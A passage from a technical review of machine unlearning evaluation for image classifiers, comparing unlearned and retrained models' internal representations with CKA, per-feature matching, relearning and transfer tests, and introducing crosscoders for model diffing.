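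Two newer architectures, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, gave similar results, but their retrained versions are questionable references. Kim and colleagues started both from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger dataset from which ImageNet-1K was drawn, so the pretraining may have included the forgotten classes.

### Ten retrained models as a yardstick

Yong and colleagues measured how much retrained models vary, which the ImageNet experiments did not do, but on a much smaller problem. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used seven unlearning methods to make it forget the airplane class, which accounts for 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. They then retrained ten reference models without airplanes, each with a different seed, which took just under one hour in total on an A100 graphics processor. They kept an eleventh retrained model out of the reference group to check that the test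 did not flag it, as a sound test should not.

The methods include SCRUB, SSD and Amnesiac (by Graves and co-authors). Boundary Shrink moves the classifier's decision boundaries. UNSIR trains the network on noise designed to make it worse at recognising the forgotten class, then repairs the network with retained data. POUR-P and POUR-D act directly on representations. The CKA columns give each model's average score against the ten retrained models, at the last layer before the classifier.

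| Model | Accuracy on airplanes | Accuracy on other classes | CKA, forget set | CKA, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| Held-out retrained | 0% | 98.7% | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.087 | 0.786 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 84.3% | 0.443 | 0.750 |
| UNSIR | 0% | 27.6% | 0.017 | 0.044 |
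| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 0.627 | 0.915 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 96.9% | 0.630 | 0.891 |

On the forget set, SSD closed only about a tenth of the gap between the original and the held-out retrained model. SCRUB was further from the retrained models than the original was, even though its accuracy was almost identical to theirs.

Yong and colleagues used a bootstrap to judge whether such gaps exceed retraining variation. They resampled the ten retrained models 10,000 times, computed the interval of scores between pairs of retrained models each time, and counted how often a given model's score fell outside it. They call a mismatch detected if the score falls outside the interval in at least 95% of resamples, report no signature if it does so in at most 5%, and treat anything in between as inconclusive. For forget-set CKA, the interval runs from 0.777 to 0.836.

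They applied this rule to six measurements: CKA on the forget and retain sets, two measures of the direction in which the representations moved, and two versions of CKA restricted to parts of the layer. Six of the seven methods failed on all six. The seventh, POUR-P, failed on four and was inconclusive on the two retain-set measurements. The held-out retrained model showed no signature on five and was inconclusive on the sixth, falling outside in 18% of resamples.

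Failing the test is evidence that an unlearned model differs from retrained ones, but passing it would not prove that the data's influence has gone. The intervals come from 45 overlapping pairs of only ten models, and they cover one class and one architecture. Yong and colleagues repeated the measurements on CIFAR-100, on the 200-class dataset TinyImageNet, and with larger or different networks, but they used one retrained reference in each case and treat these results as qualitative. Some of the methods also stopped working in these settings, as the models' outputs alone show. SCRUB still recognised 68% of the forgotten class with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, and SSD fell to 23% accuracy on the retained classes of TinyImageNet.

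Even on CIFAR-10, the unlearned models match the retrained model in accuracy but not in all their outputs. A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to predict whether an example was in the training data. Its score on the forget set was 26% for the held-out retrained model, 40% for SCRUB, and 4% to 5% for Amnesiac and SSD. Because these scores differ, the experiment does not reproduce the theorem's case of identical outputs, but it does show that a model with low forget accuracy and high retain accuracy can have features that retraining would not have produced.

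How large the mismatch looks depends on the layer and the similarity measure. At three earlier points in the network, even the original had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained model, and only Boundary Shrink and UNSIR stood out. Yong and colleagues also tried SVCCA, an older measure that keeps each layer's main directions and correlates them across the two networks. With SVCCA, the held-out retrained model scored lower in the last two layers, and the unlearned models appeared closer to it. They prefer CKA because it more reliably finds correspondences between independently trained networks, which the test depends on.

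### Whether ancestry explains the gap

The retain-set scores partly test whether unlearned models differ from the retrained ones only because they descend from a different training run. The original model comes from that run and has not undergone unlearning. On retained images, it scores 0.916 with the retrained models, just inside the interval for pairs of retrained models (0.914 to 0.936), while the held-out retrained model scores 0.926. On this data, descending from the original should therefore lower an unlearned model's score by about 0.01. SCRUB scores roughly 0.1 lower than the original and Amnesiac 0.13 lower, and these drops must have happened during unlearning.

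The forget-set scores cannot settle the question in the same way, because the original's 0.580 reflects both coming from a different training run and having trained on airplanes, and no model in the experiment separates the two effects. The retain-set result suggests that the effect of training on airplanes is much larger. Training an original model on a different tenth class instead of airplanes would show how much of the gap comes from airplanes.

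The training procedure also makes the test easier to pass. Yong and colleagues describe the retrained models as trained from scratch, but they started the CIFAR-10 networks from weights trained on CIFAR-100. That shared start probably makes all the models more alike than if they had started from unrelated random weights. Differences in starting weights could reduce similarity more in networks that did start that way, including the ResNet-50 models of Kim and colleagues.

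### The direction of the change

CKA measures how far apart two arrangements are, but not the direction of the change from one to the other. Yong and colleagues therefore averaged each model's representations over a set of images and subtracted the original model's average. This gives one vector from the original to the unlearned model and another from the original to a retrained model. The cosine between them is 1 if unlearning and retraining moved the average in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It captures the shift shared across images, which CKA removes by centring. Unlike CKA, it requires each unit to represent roughly the same thing in every model, which is plausible on CIFAR-10 because the models started from the same weights.

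On airplanes, the methods moved mostly in the right direction, with cosines of 0.93 for SCRUB, 0.88 for SSD and 0.77 for Amnesiac, compared with 0.96 for the held-out retrained model. On the retained images, the cosines were −0.28 for SCRUB, −0.34 for SSD and 0.28 for Amnesiac, and the held-out retrained model's was also lower, at 0.54.

The objection about ancestry has more force here. Suppose that the averages of the original and of two retrained models scatter around a common centre, by equal amounts and in unrelated directions. The arrows from the original to the two retrained models then have a cosine of 0.5, because both start from the same off-centre point. The observed 0.54 is close to that, so retraining may not move the retained images in any consistent direction. By contrast, an unlearned model starts at the original, so its expected cosine is 0 if its change has nothing to do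 with retraining. Ancestry could therefore explain a good part of the difference between 0.54 and the unlearned models' scores, and of the failures on this measurement in the bootstrap test.

The negative values need a different explanation, because they mean that SCRUB and SSD moved the retained images away from their positions in the retrained models. On retained images, the average shift was 4.6 times as long as under retraining for SCRUB and 2.6 times as long for SSD, compared with 1.1 and 1.3 times on the forget set. Both methods disturb the classes they are supposed to leave alone, without visibly reducing accuracy.

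Yong and colleagues also argue that the remaining mismatch on airplanes is concentrated along the direction in which retraining moves them. They split each representation into the part along that direction and the rest, and computed CKA for each part. The part along the direction scored lower for every method, but a single direction can score low for trivial reasons, so they repeated this with 100 random directions and with the 45 directions that join pairs of retrained models. The pattern held only for some methods. POUR-P and POUR-D scored below both sets of controls. SSD scored about the same as along a typical random direction, and SCRUB also showed no special concentration compared with the random controls. For Amnesiac and UNSIR, both parts matched retraining badly.

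### Relearning from five images

To test whether the mismatch includes leftover knowledge of airplanes, Yong and colleagues fine-tuned the models on five forgotten images and counted the epochs until accuracy on airplane test images reached 90%.

| Model | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
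| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | none |

The SSD and POUR-D results fit the idea of leftover knowledge, because both models recovered in fewer epochs than any retrained model and kept most of their accuracy on the other classes. SCRUB's recovery in four or five epochs is less informative, because its model got no images from the other classes right. It probably learned to label every image as an airplane, which is enough to score well when fine-tuning uses only airplanes.

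Methods whose representations differed more from those of the retrained models did not always recover faster. Of the methods with good outputs, Amnesiac had by far the lowest forget-set CKA with the retrained models, 0.087, but it never recovered. POUR-D, which had the highest, recovered faster than SSD. Amnesiac may have scrambled the original features instead of leaving them in place. Measuring its CKA with the original model would help to test this, but Yong and colleagues do not report that comparison for any of the unlearned models. The order of the recovery times is also tentative, because each method had at most three runs.

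### The misaligned final classifier

Gao and colleagues offer an explanation for how a class can disappear from a model's predictions while its features remain. When a classifier trains until its training error is close to zero, a pattern called neural collapse often appears. The last-layer representations of each class cluster tightly around their average, the class averages spread out as evenly as possible, and the classifier's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's average. The classifier gives an image the label whose weights align best with the image's representation.

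Gao and colleagues found that, after unlearning, the weights for the retained classes still pointed along their class averages, while the weights for the forgotten class had turned away from theirs. They prove that an idealised version of gradient ascent with a retain-set term would do this. If neural collapse is perfect and the class averages μ stay fixed, the weights for the forgotten class k become −(1 − γ)μₖ, with γ between 0 and 1, so they point opposite to the class average. The weights for each retained class i become proportional to αμᵢ + βμₖ, with α and β also between 0 and 1. Images of the forgotten class then have a cosine of −1 with their own class's weights and a higher cosine with every other class's, so a classifier that picks the highest cosine never assigns them to class k.

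The proof shows that accuracy on the forgotten class can reach zero without any change in the features, but it assumes fixed features, so it cannot show that they stay fixed in practice. Gao and colleagues confirmed the result by updating only the classifier's weights during unlearning, which leaves the original model's features unchanged. When they used random labels to remove one CIFAR-10 class, the model scored 0% on that class and 93.4% on the others, compared with 92.9% on the others when the whole network was updated. Most of the other methods gave similar results, though SCRUB left 5% accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-100 class. In ImageNet experiments by Kim and colleagues, freezing the lower layers had a similar effect for several methods.

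Full unlearning does alter the features, and how much information appears to survive depends on how it is measured. Besides using linear probes, Gao and colleagues classified each image by the nearest class average, which requires no classifier training. On CIFAR-10, this method recovered the forgotten class in 80% of cases after unlearning with random labels and 94% after SalUn, but only 47% for the retrained model. On CIFAR-100, the random-labels model also scored higher than the retrained one (87% versus 70%), although the linear probe had found no excess for the same model.

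Probe results also vary between laboratories. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues recovered the missing class from a retrained ResNet-18 with 77% accuracy, while Yong and colleagues reached 45%. Yong's group probed only for airplanes, trained the probe for ten epochs at a low learning rate, and used networks that started from CIFAR-100 weights. Any of these choices could have contributed to the difference. A probe score from one study therefore cannot serve as the retraining baseline in another.

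Both groups nevertheless find that SCRUB is close to retraining on this probe, with 75% against 77% in one study and 46% against 45% in the other. But its forget-set CKA of 0.517 is far outside the retraining interval. These results are compatible because the probe tests whether one label is readable, while CKA measures whether the whole arrangement of the airplane images matches. SCRUB seems to make the class less readable by about as much as retraining does, but it also rearranges the images in a way that retraining does not.

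Jeon and co-authors (2024) proposed a measure of information that does not depend on the shape of the arrangement. As Kim and colleagues describe it, their Information Difference Index estimates the mutual information between a network's intermediate features and the labels to be forgotten. Mutual information measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the label, and rotating or stretching the features does not change it. Because the index uses a retrained model as its reference, information that would remain after retraining does not count as a failure. However, estimating the index requires training extra classifiers on the features, so the result depends partly on training choices, as it does with probes. The index also covers only the forgotten labels, so it would miss the kind of damage that SCRUB and SSD cause to retained classes.

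### Methods that target the representations

Most unlearning methods aim at the outputs, but POUR (Le et al., 2025) aims at the representations. Its variant POUR-P projects the last-layer representation and leaves the earlier layers unchanged, while POUR-D trains the network. In tests by Yong et al., the two variants had the best forget-set CKA, 0.627 and 0.630, compared with 0.580 for the original model. That increase covers only about a fifth of the distance to the held-out retrained model. A linear probe recovered airplanes from POUR-P in 83% of cases, more than from any other unlearned model they tested, so POUR-P is among the best by CKA but the worst by the probe. Yong et al. also cite Erase at the Core (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) as a method that works on representations, but they did not include it in the comparison with retrained models.

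Gao and colleagues tried to prevent the misalignment by fixing the classifier's weights for each class at that class's average representation, so that the network cannot suppress a class by turning its weights away. Combined with UNSIR on CIFAR-10, this variant reduced probe accuracy on the forgotten class to 31% and kept 92% accuracy on the others. It worked badly with random labels. The model itself still recognised the forgotten class in 81% of cases, and the probe did so in 86%. That probe accuracy is higher than the 77% they report for the retrained model, although they state that their variants consistently fall below it.

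### Whether an unlearned model has to match retraining inside

The UNSIR variant's 31% is far below the retrained model's 77%. If retraining is the target, the method removed too much. Gao and colleagues count the result as a success because they think a good method might also remove features that transfer to the missing class. In their view, unlearning can outperform retraining, and a successful model need not reproduce the retrained model's representations.

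*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou, 2026) scores unlearned models by a different standard, which also does not require matching representations. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, using an architecture borrowed from language models. To compute its main score, the benchmark takes the difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on the forget, retain and test data, subtracts each difference from 1 and multiplies the results. A second score replaces forget accuracy with the result of a membership inference attack. An unlearned model can reach the maximum of 1 on both scores even if its representations are unlike those of any retrained model.

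Some methods do well by this standard. Zhao and colleagues removed 3,000 individual training images from a Swin-Tiny model trained on CIFAR-100, combining gradient ascent with training on the retain set. They removed the images in three groups, from the least memorised to the most. The unlearned model scored 0.975 on the accuracy measure, compared with 0.670 for the original. Using CKA, they found that unlearning mainly changes the later layers, and that this concentration is sharper in ViT than in Swin-Tiny.

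Layer comparisons are also harder to use when unlearning removes individual images rather than whole classes. On CIFAR-10, the retrained vision transformers still classified 86% to 94% of the forgotten images correctly, because they had trained on other images of the same classes and had started from pretrained weights. This leaves little difference for a whole-layer score to detect, and Kim and colleagues expect CKA to be too insensitive for the removal of single examples.

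The appropriate standard depends on what happens to the model after unlearning. If it stays fixed and outsiders see only its predictions, agreement in outputs covers most of what they could learn. Dolgova and colleagues showed that if somebody fine-tunes the model, the overlaps between representations determine how relearning one forgotten example affects another, so a model whose overlaps differ from a retrained model's will respond differently. Removing more information than retraining does can also weaken privacy, because features that are unusually poor at recognising one class can reveal which class somebody asked to have removed.

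## Matching single features against retrained models

A whole-layer score such as CKA compares two layers with a single symmetric number, so it does not show whether the unlearned model lacks a feature that the retrained model has or has one that the retrained model lacks. Dolgova and colleagues match features one at a time to distinguish these cases, because their XOR model had shown that retraining can add features as well as remove them. The experiments in their preprint use image classifiers small enough to retrain many times.

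### From activations to features

The definition of a feature comes from *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (Jiang, Baek and Kolter, 2023). The paper uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. It does not treat each unit of a network as a feature, because several units often carry the same information and one feature can be spread over many units.

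The analysis starts with a fixed list of N images and the activations they produce in the last layer before the prediction head. After subtracting each unit's average over the images, it finds the direction with the most variation, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are called components, and each image has a score along each one. A component's N scores, scaled to unit length, form its response pattern u, and the sum of their squares before scaling is its strength λ. The same u and λ make up the centred Gram matrix in Proposition 3.1.

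Response patterns can be used to compare networks whose units do not correspond. If a component in one network scores high on the same images as a component in another, their patterns are strongly correlated. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so only the size of the correlation matters.

Dolgova and colleagues train 20 models that differ only in their random seed and keep the K strongest components of each. They correlate every pair of components from different models and set a threshold, γ_corr, at the 90th percentile of these correlations. They then group the components into clusters in which every pair has a correlation of at least γ_corr. Components of the same model are uncorrelated, so a cluster contains at most one from each model. Each cluster counts as one feature. Its pattern c is the average of its members' patterns, rescaled to unit length, and its strength w is the average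 of their strengths.

A single retrained model would be a poor reference because many features do not recur across models. Jiang and colleagues took 50 components from each of 20 networks trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10, and these formed 680 clusters, with an average of about 1.5 components each. Features that occurred in many images tended to appear in many of the models.

### Scoring the matches in both directions

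Call the reference set of models R and the set under evaluation M. For each feature t of the reference set, Dolgova and colleagues search the K strongest components of every model in M for the one whose pattern correlates most strongly with cₜ. The size of that correlation is ρₜ, and the penalty is

dₜ = √(1 − min(1, ρₜ/γ)²).

The matching threshold γ is twice γ_corr, or 1 if doubling would exceed 1. A feature matched at or above γ incurs no penalty, and a feature that correlates with nothing in M incurs the full penalty of 1. The discrepancy weights each penalty by the feature's strength:

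D(R, M) = √(Σₜ wₜ²dₜ²) / √(Σₜ wₜ²).

Suppose the retrained models have three features and γ is 0.6.

| Retrained feature | Strength w | Best match ρ | Penalty d | w × d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The discrepancy is √(1.2² + 1²)/√(4² + 2² + 1²) ≈ 0.34. If A were the only missing feature, the discrepancy would be 4/√21 ≈ 0.87. The formula squares the strengths because a feature of strength λ with no counterpart adds λ² to the squared difference between the centred Gram matrices.

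With the retrained models as the reference, only missing features raise the score. An unlearned model could keep every feature of the forgotten classes without any penalty, provided that it also had all the retrained ones. To find such leftovers, Dolgova and colleagues swap the roles, treating the unlearned models' features as the reference and looking for each one among the retrained models. The two-sided discrepancy combines the results:

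D↔ = √[(Σ w²d² over retrained features + Σ w²d² over unlearned features) / Σ w² over retrained features].

If the unlearned models in the example also had one feature of strength 2 with no counterpart, and all their other features were matched, the two-sided discrepancy would be √((2.44 + 4)/21) ≈ 0.55. The discrepancy can exceed 1 because the denominator contains only the retrained strengths.

The score does not penalize a change in a matched feature's strength, so the example would get the same score if feature A were only a tenth as strong in the unlearned model as in the retrained one. Dolgova and colleagues therefore compared strengths separately, taking the ten strongest features of the original models and finding the closest component in each of the other sets. Several unlearning methods had changed the strengths substantially, sometimes much more on forgotten images than on test images.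 Proposition 3.1 depends on strengths as well as patterns, so two models with zero discrepancy could still respond differently to further training.

### Twenty classes removed from CIFAR-100

The main experiment uses ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. The researchers started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 superclasses of five. They removed one class from each superclass, or 20% of the training data, so the retrained models were still trained on the other four classes in each superclass. Each set of models had 20 seeds and used 75 components per model, and the feature results are averages over three independently built sets. The pretraining data may have included some of the forgotten classes, as with the pretrained networks of Kim and colleagues.

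Four of the eight unlearning methods have appeared in earlier sections: fine-tuning, random labels, SalUn and NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set. The other four work as follows:

- Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would change if the forget set were absent and applies that change directly.
- Representation Unlearning, by Almudévar and Ortega, modifies the learned representations explicitly.
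- AMUN, as *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes it, searches close to each forgotten image for an altered version that the model misclassifies, then fine-tunes the model on these images with their wrong labels.
- Local Teacher Distillation (LTD), introduced by Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, trains a small "teacher" network on the retained images whose representations are closest to the forget set. The teacher's predicted probabilities for the forgotten images then replace random labels.

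The retrained models lacked some of the original model's features and had about as many new ones. On the forgotten images, none of the eight unlearning methods produced features close to those of the retrained models. Influence unlearning left the features very close to the original's, which is unsurprising because its models still classified all the forgotten training images correctly.

Representation Unlearning came closest to retraining in accuracy of the eight methods, with an average gap of about one percentage point across retained, forgotten and test images. Yet its features had the largest discrepancy from retraining on the forgotten images, larger than that of influence unlearning, which had barely moved from the original model. Representation Unlearning had changed the features considerably without bringing them closer to the retrained ones. NegGrad+ also failed to match the retrained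 features, mainly because it lacked some of them, not because it had extra ones. Dolgova and colleagues take this as a sign that it suppresses too much.

Unlearning may remove features that forgotten and retained classes share, which retraining would keep. Dolgova and Stich used gradient ascent or random labels to unlearn the digit 9 in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Compared with retraining, accuracy fell most on the digits whose representations were closest to those of 9. They also proved for linear regression that the extra loss gradient ascent causes on a retained example grows, to a first approximation, with the square of its overlap with the deleted example. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, every removed class had four related classes in the retain set, so random labels could easily have disrupted features used to recognize them.

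### Other architectures and smaller deletions

Dolgova and colleagues repeated the class removal with ResNet-56, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 without pretraining. Again, methods with similar accuracy produced features at very different distances from those of the original and retrained models.

This setting also shows that comparing against only one retrained model can be misleading. Separately retrained ViT-Tiny models had a much higher CKA with the reference model than any unlearned model did. Separately retrained ResNet-56 models were much less similar to one another, and AMUN was as similar to the reference as they were, or slightly more so. The ViT-Tiny models all started from the same pretrained weights, which probably helped keep them similar.

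The researchers also tested a smaller deletion aimed at a visual shortcut. They took 20 CIFAR-100 classes of sea animals and plants, then removed only the sea animal images with distinctly blue borders and the plant images with distinctly green ones. These roughly 2,300 images made up 4.64% of the training set. The unlearning methods again left substantial mismatches with the retrained models. The reported scores cover all features together, so they do not show whether any method removed the colour shortcut.

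In the last setting, a ViT-Tiny model learned to read digits in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and then had to forget one digit. Most of the unlearned models kept features close to the original model's. The methods differed so little that Dolgova and colleagues advise against ranking them. They also do not assume that every deletion changes what a retrained model learns.

### Relearning half of the forgotten images

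To test whether the mismatch affects later training, the researchers froze each model's representation, discarded its prediction head and trained a new one. When they trained the new head only on the retain set, every method scored 0% on the forgotten images, including influence unlearning, which had scored 100% with its old head. This is weak evidence of forgetting, because a head trained without examples of a class is unlikely to predict it.

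In the partial relearning test, the researchers trained the new head on the retain set and half of the forgotten images, then measured its accuracy on all the forgotten images. Unlike the birthplaces of invented people, images of one class resemble one another, so even a retrained model should do well on the unseen half. The useful measure is how much the unlearned model's accuracy differs from the retrained model's after the same training.

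For most methods, this difference grew with the two-sided discrepancy on the forgotten images. The discrepancy predicted the size of the difference but not its direction, since some unlearned models ended up more accurate than the retrained one and others less accurate. Representation Unlearning had one of the largest differences despite its nearly perfect scores before relearning.

The original model and influence unlearning formed a separate group that did not follow this trend. Dolgova and colleagues attribute this to features that make the forgotten classes easy to recover. The discrepancy alone is therefore not enough to predict relearning. It also matters whether the discrepancy consists of intact original features or of features that unlearning has damaged, and the distance from the original model helps to distinguish the two.

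### Transfer to flowers and pets

In the second test, the researchers trained a new head for a different task, recognising flower species in Flowers-102 or cat and dog breeds in Oxford-IIIT Pets. They computed the one-directional discrepancy, which counts only missing retrained features, on images from the new task. The table gives the Flowers-102 results alongside each method's accuracy on CIFAR-100 training images before the head was changed.

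| Model | Retained images | Forgotten images | Discrepancy on flower images | Flowers-102 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0 | 90.29% |
| Original | – | – | 0.049 | 89.71% |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.050 | 89.69% |
| Representation Unlearning | 100.0% | 2.8% | 0.079 | 85.61% |
| LTD | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.099 | 85.49% |
| SalUn | 94.9% | 0.9% | 0.134 | 80.40% |
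| Fine-tuning | 94.1% | 0.3% | 0.139 | 79.62% |
| NegGrad+ | 97.2% | 0.0% | 0.144 | 84.44% |
| AMUN | 93.7% | 2.1% | 0.151 | 78.00% |
| Random labels | 93.3% | 0.4% | 0.160 | 75.46% |

Across methods, accuracy on Flowers-102 fell as the discrepancy rose, with NegGrad+ the only exception. On Oxford-IIIT Pets, accuracy also dropped more when the discrepancy was larger. The model unlearned with LTD lacked fewer of the retrained model's features than the one unlearned with random labels, and its transfer accuracy was ten percentage points higher. This fits the idea that arbitrary labels damage features the retained classes share.

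The original model is closer to the retrained models than any unlearned model is, in both discrepancy and accuracy. It learned from all the retained classes and its features haven't been disrupted since, so on flower images it has nearly all the features that a retrained model has. It also has features learned from the forgotten classes, but the one-directional measure ignores these extra features, and they don't harm flower recognition. A developer who left the original unchanged would therefore get an excellent score, and influence unlearning, which did almost nothing to it, has the best score of the eight methods.

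A low one-directional discrepancy therefore shows only that a model has kept or acquired the features that retraining produces. It measures damage and cannot show that the model has forgotten anything. To assess forgetting, an evaluator must also compute the discrepancy in the reverse direction, on images where leftover features would appear, such as the forget set.

The table also weakens the case that the discrepancy reveals something ordinary evaluation misses. Ranking the methods by their accuracy on retained images gives their order on Flowers-102, with NegGrad+ in its correct place, except that influence unlearning and Representation Unlearning tie at 100.0%. The discrepancy helps there because it correctly ranks influence unlearning higher. For the other six methods, poor transfer might reflect general damage to the network, which accuracy on retained images already shows.

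### Restoring and removing features

A correlation across eight methods cannot show that the mismatched features cause the later behaviour. Dolgova and colleagues therefore changed those features directly. They paired each unlearned model with the retrained model of the same seed and used three operations:

- Ablation subtracts a component's contribution from the unlearned representation. They used this on unlearned features without a good match among the retrained models.
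- Injection takes the retrained model's response to each image for a missing feature and adds it to the unlearned representation as an extra activation.
- Substitution combines the two, using the direction of a removed component to carry the response of a missing one.

They applied these operations in four stages. In the first, they corrected enough features, chosen in random order, to account for at least a quarter of the measured discrepancy. In the last, they corrected every feature that contributed to it. After each stage, they froze the modified representation and trained a new head.

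For SalUn, injecting the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy on both transfer tasks, but injecting the same number of random responses did not. In partial relearning, substitution considerably reduced the gap from retraining. A control that removed the same features but injected random responses reduced it less, so part of the improvement came from the removal alone.

LTD and NegGrad+ also moved towards retraining, and NegGrad+ showed the clearest trend. AMUN's gap after partial relearning was initially in the opposite direction from SalUn's. Substituting the retrained features narrowed this gap, while substituting random ones widened it. The relearning results for all four methods also held on forgotten images that were not used to select or construct the changes. SalUn behaved similarly in the experiment with blue and green borders.

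These interventions are better evidence than the correlations, but the random controls are weak. Each random response is a weighted sum of the unlearned model's own activations, which the new head already receives, so it adds no information. An injected feature comes from another network that performs well on the task, and almost any useful signal from that network might help. A more demanding control would inject features from the original model, which reaches nearly the same Flowers-102 accuracy as the retrained one. If these worked equally well, the improvement would come from repairing damage rather than from recovering what is specific to retraining.

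The procedure is also only a diagnostic. It needs the retrained model's response to every image, including the test images, so a developer could not use it to repair an unlearned model without already having the retrained model.

### What the score depends on

The discrepancy describes how models respond to a particular list of images. Representation Unlearning had the largest two-sided discrepancy on forgotten images but the second-smallest one-directional discrepancy on flowers. Some of that contrast may come from the different versions of the measure, but other research shows that the choice of images matters too. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets using CKA. How similar two models appeared often depended on the dataset, especially for models trained to predict labels, like the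 classifiers in these unlearning experiments.

Dolgova and colleagues examine only the last layer before the head. This choice is easier to defend because it fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that unlearning mainly changes the later layers.

The matching threshold is partly a matter of judgement. Two models with 75 components each have 5,625 pairs, of which at most 75 can be one-to-one matches. A threshold at the 90th percentile is therefore loose, since it lets through about 560 pairs. Dolgova and colleagues found that using γ_corr itself as the threshold counted many moderately similar components as full matches, so they doubled it. They chose the multiplier by checking that independent sets of retrained models stayed close to one another. The relationship with Flowers-102 accuracy also held at other multipliers.

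The number of models also affects the score, because the best match can come from any model in the set. With 20 models and 75 components each, there are 1,500 candidates. A feature counts as recovered even if only one of the 20 unlearned models recovers it, but a developer would deploy just one model, which might not be that one. In tests with 10, 20 and 30 ResNet-56 models per set, larger sets brought independent groups of retrained models closer together. The overall comparison of the methods stayed the same, but some individual scores changed.

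Principal components are also ambiguous when two features are about equally strong. The analysis may return the two features separately for one model, but return their sum and difference for another. Each component then has a correlation of only about 0.71 with its closest counterpart, so a threshold above that value would produce a penalty even though the two layers encode the same information. Searching across 20 models reduces the problem but may not eliminate it.

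As with CKA, weighting by strength can hide features that matter. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to compute two properties of its input, an easy one defined by a linear rule and a hard one defined by a nonlinear rule. The network computed both perfectly on new data. In the layer before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. If these were two features with strengths 50 and 5, a model lacking only the hard one would have a discrepancy of about 0.10, compared with nearly 1 for a model lacking only the easy one.

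The comparison may leave out a weak feature, because Dolgova and colleagues keep only enough components to cover at least 80% of the total strength. They kept 75 components for ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-100, 30 for ResNet-56 and 20 for SVHN. Jiang and colleagues instead recommend keeping enough components for the prediction head to remain about as accurate as before.

This limitation is a problem for the XOR argument. Lampinen and colleagues note that networks can compute XOR in several ways whose representations cannot be converted into one another. Retrained models might all learn an XOR feature but represent it so differently that their components do not cluster. The measure could then miss the kind of feature that, according to the theory, retraining will add. However, Lampinen's group found in earlier experiments that feature strength does influence which features a model uses when it learns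 a later task (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, 2024).

The measure takes too much compute to be practical outside research. Each comparison needs 20 retrained models and 20 runs of the unlearning method, and the main experiment repeated this for three sets. The results might still help developers choose an unlearning method for models that are too expensive to retrain.

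The components also may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Jiang and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in images that shared a single component, and the most common components appeared in nearly every class. Images that shared several components did look alike. A high discrepancy can therefore show that strong features are missing without identifying what the model can no longer detect.

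## Sparse feature dictionaries trained before and after unlearning

Principal components must be at right angles to one another, so a layer cannot have more of them than it has activations. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have activations by letting the directions for different concepts overlap. Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders are used to find such directions, and the resulting features often correspond to something a person can name, such as chemistry vocabulary. Researchers use these methods mainly on language models, and they can rarely afford to train 20 copies of a language model for a comparison.

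### One dictionary for two models

A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activation vector x and computes a list of feature activations,

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions,

x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + b_dec.

The direction dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write the training loss, averaged over many inputs, as

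‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, rises with every active feature, so training leads to only a few active features per input. The constant λ sets the trade-off between the two terms. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty by halving the activations and doubling the decoder vectors, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

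A researcher could train one autoencoder on the original model and another on the unlearned model, then try to pair up their features. But two training runs can divide the same activations into different features, so a mismatch might say nothing about unlearning. A crosscoder avoids the pairing by learning both sets of features at once. The same text goes through both models, and the encoder reads the original model's activations x_O together with the unlearned model's activations x_U:

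f = ReLU(W_O x_O + W_U x_U + b_enc).

The two models share these feature activations, but each has its own decoder vectors. With d_O and d_U for the two decoder vectors of a feature, the loss is

‖x_O − x̂_O‖² + ‖x_U − x̂_U‖² + λ Σ f(‖d_O‖ + ‖d_U‖),

where the last sum runs over all features. As Lindsey and colleagues explain, a crosscoder treats a feature as the same in two places if it is active on the same inputs, even if it points in different directions. The method therefore also works for models whose units do not correspond.

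Adding the two norms in the penalty tends to push one of them to zero. Suppose a feature's decoder norm is 3 for the original model and 0.1 for the unlearned one. A small decrease in the smaller norm lowers the sum by the same amount. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined together, √(3² + 0.1²), the same decrease would lower it by only about a thirtieth as much.

The relative decoder norm summarises which model a feature belongs to:

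R = ‖d_O‖ / (‖d_O‖ + ‖d_U‖).

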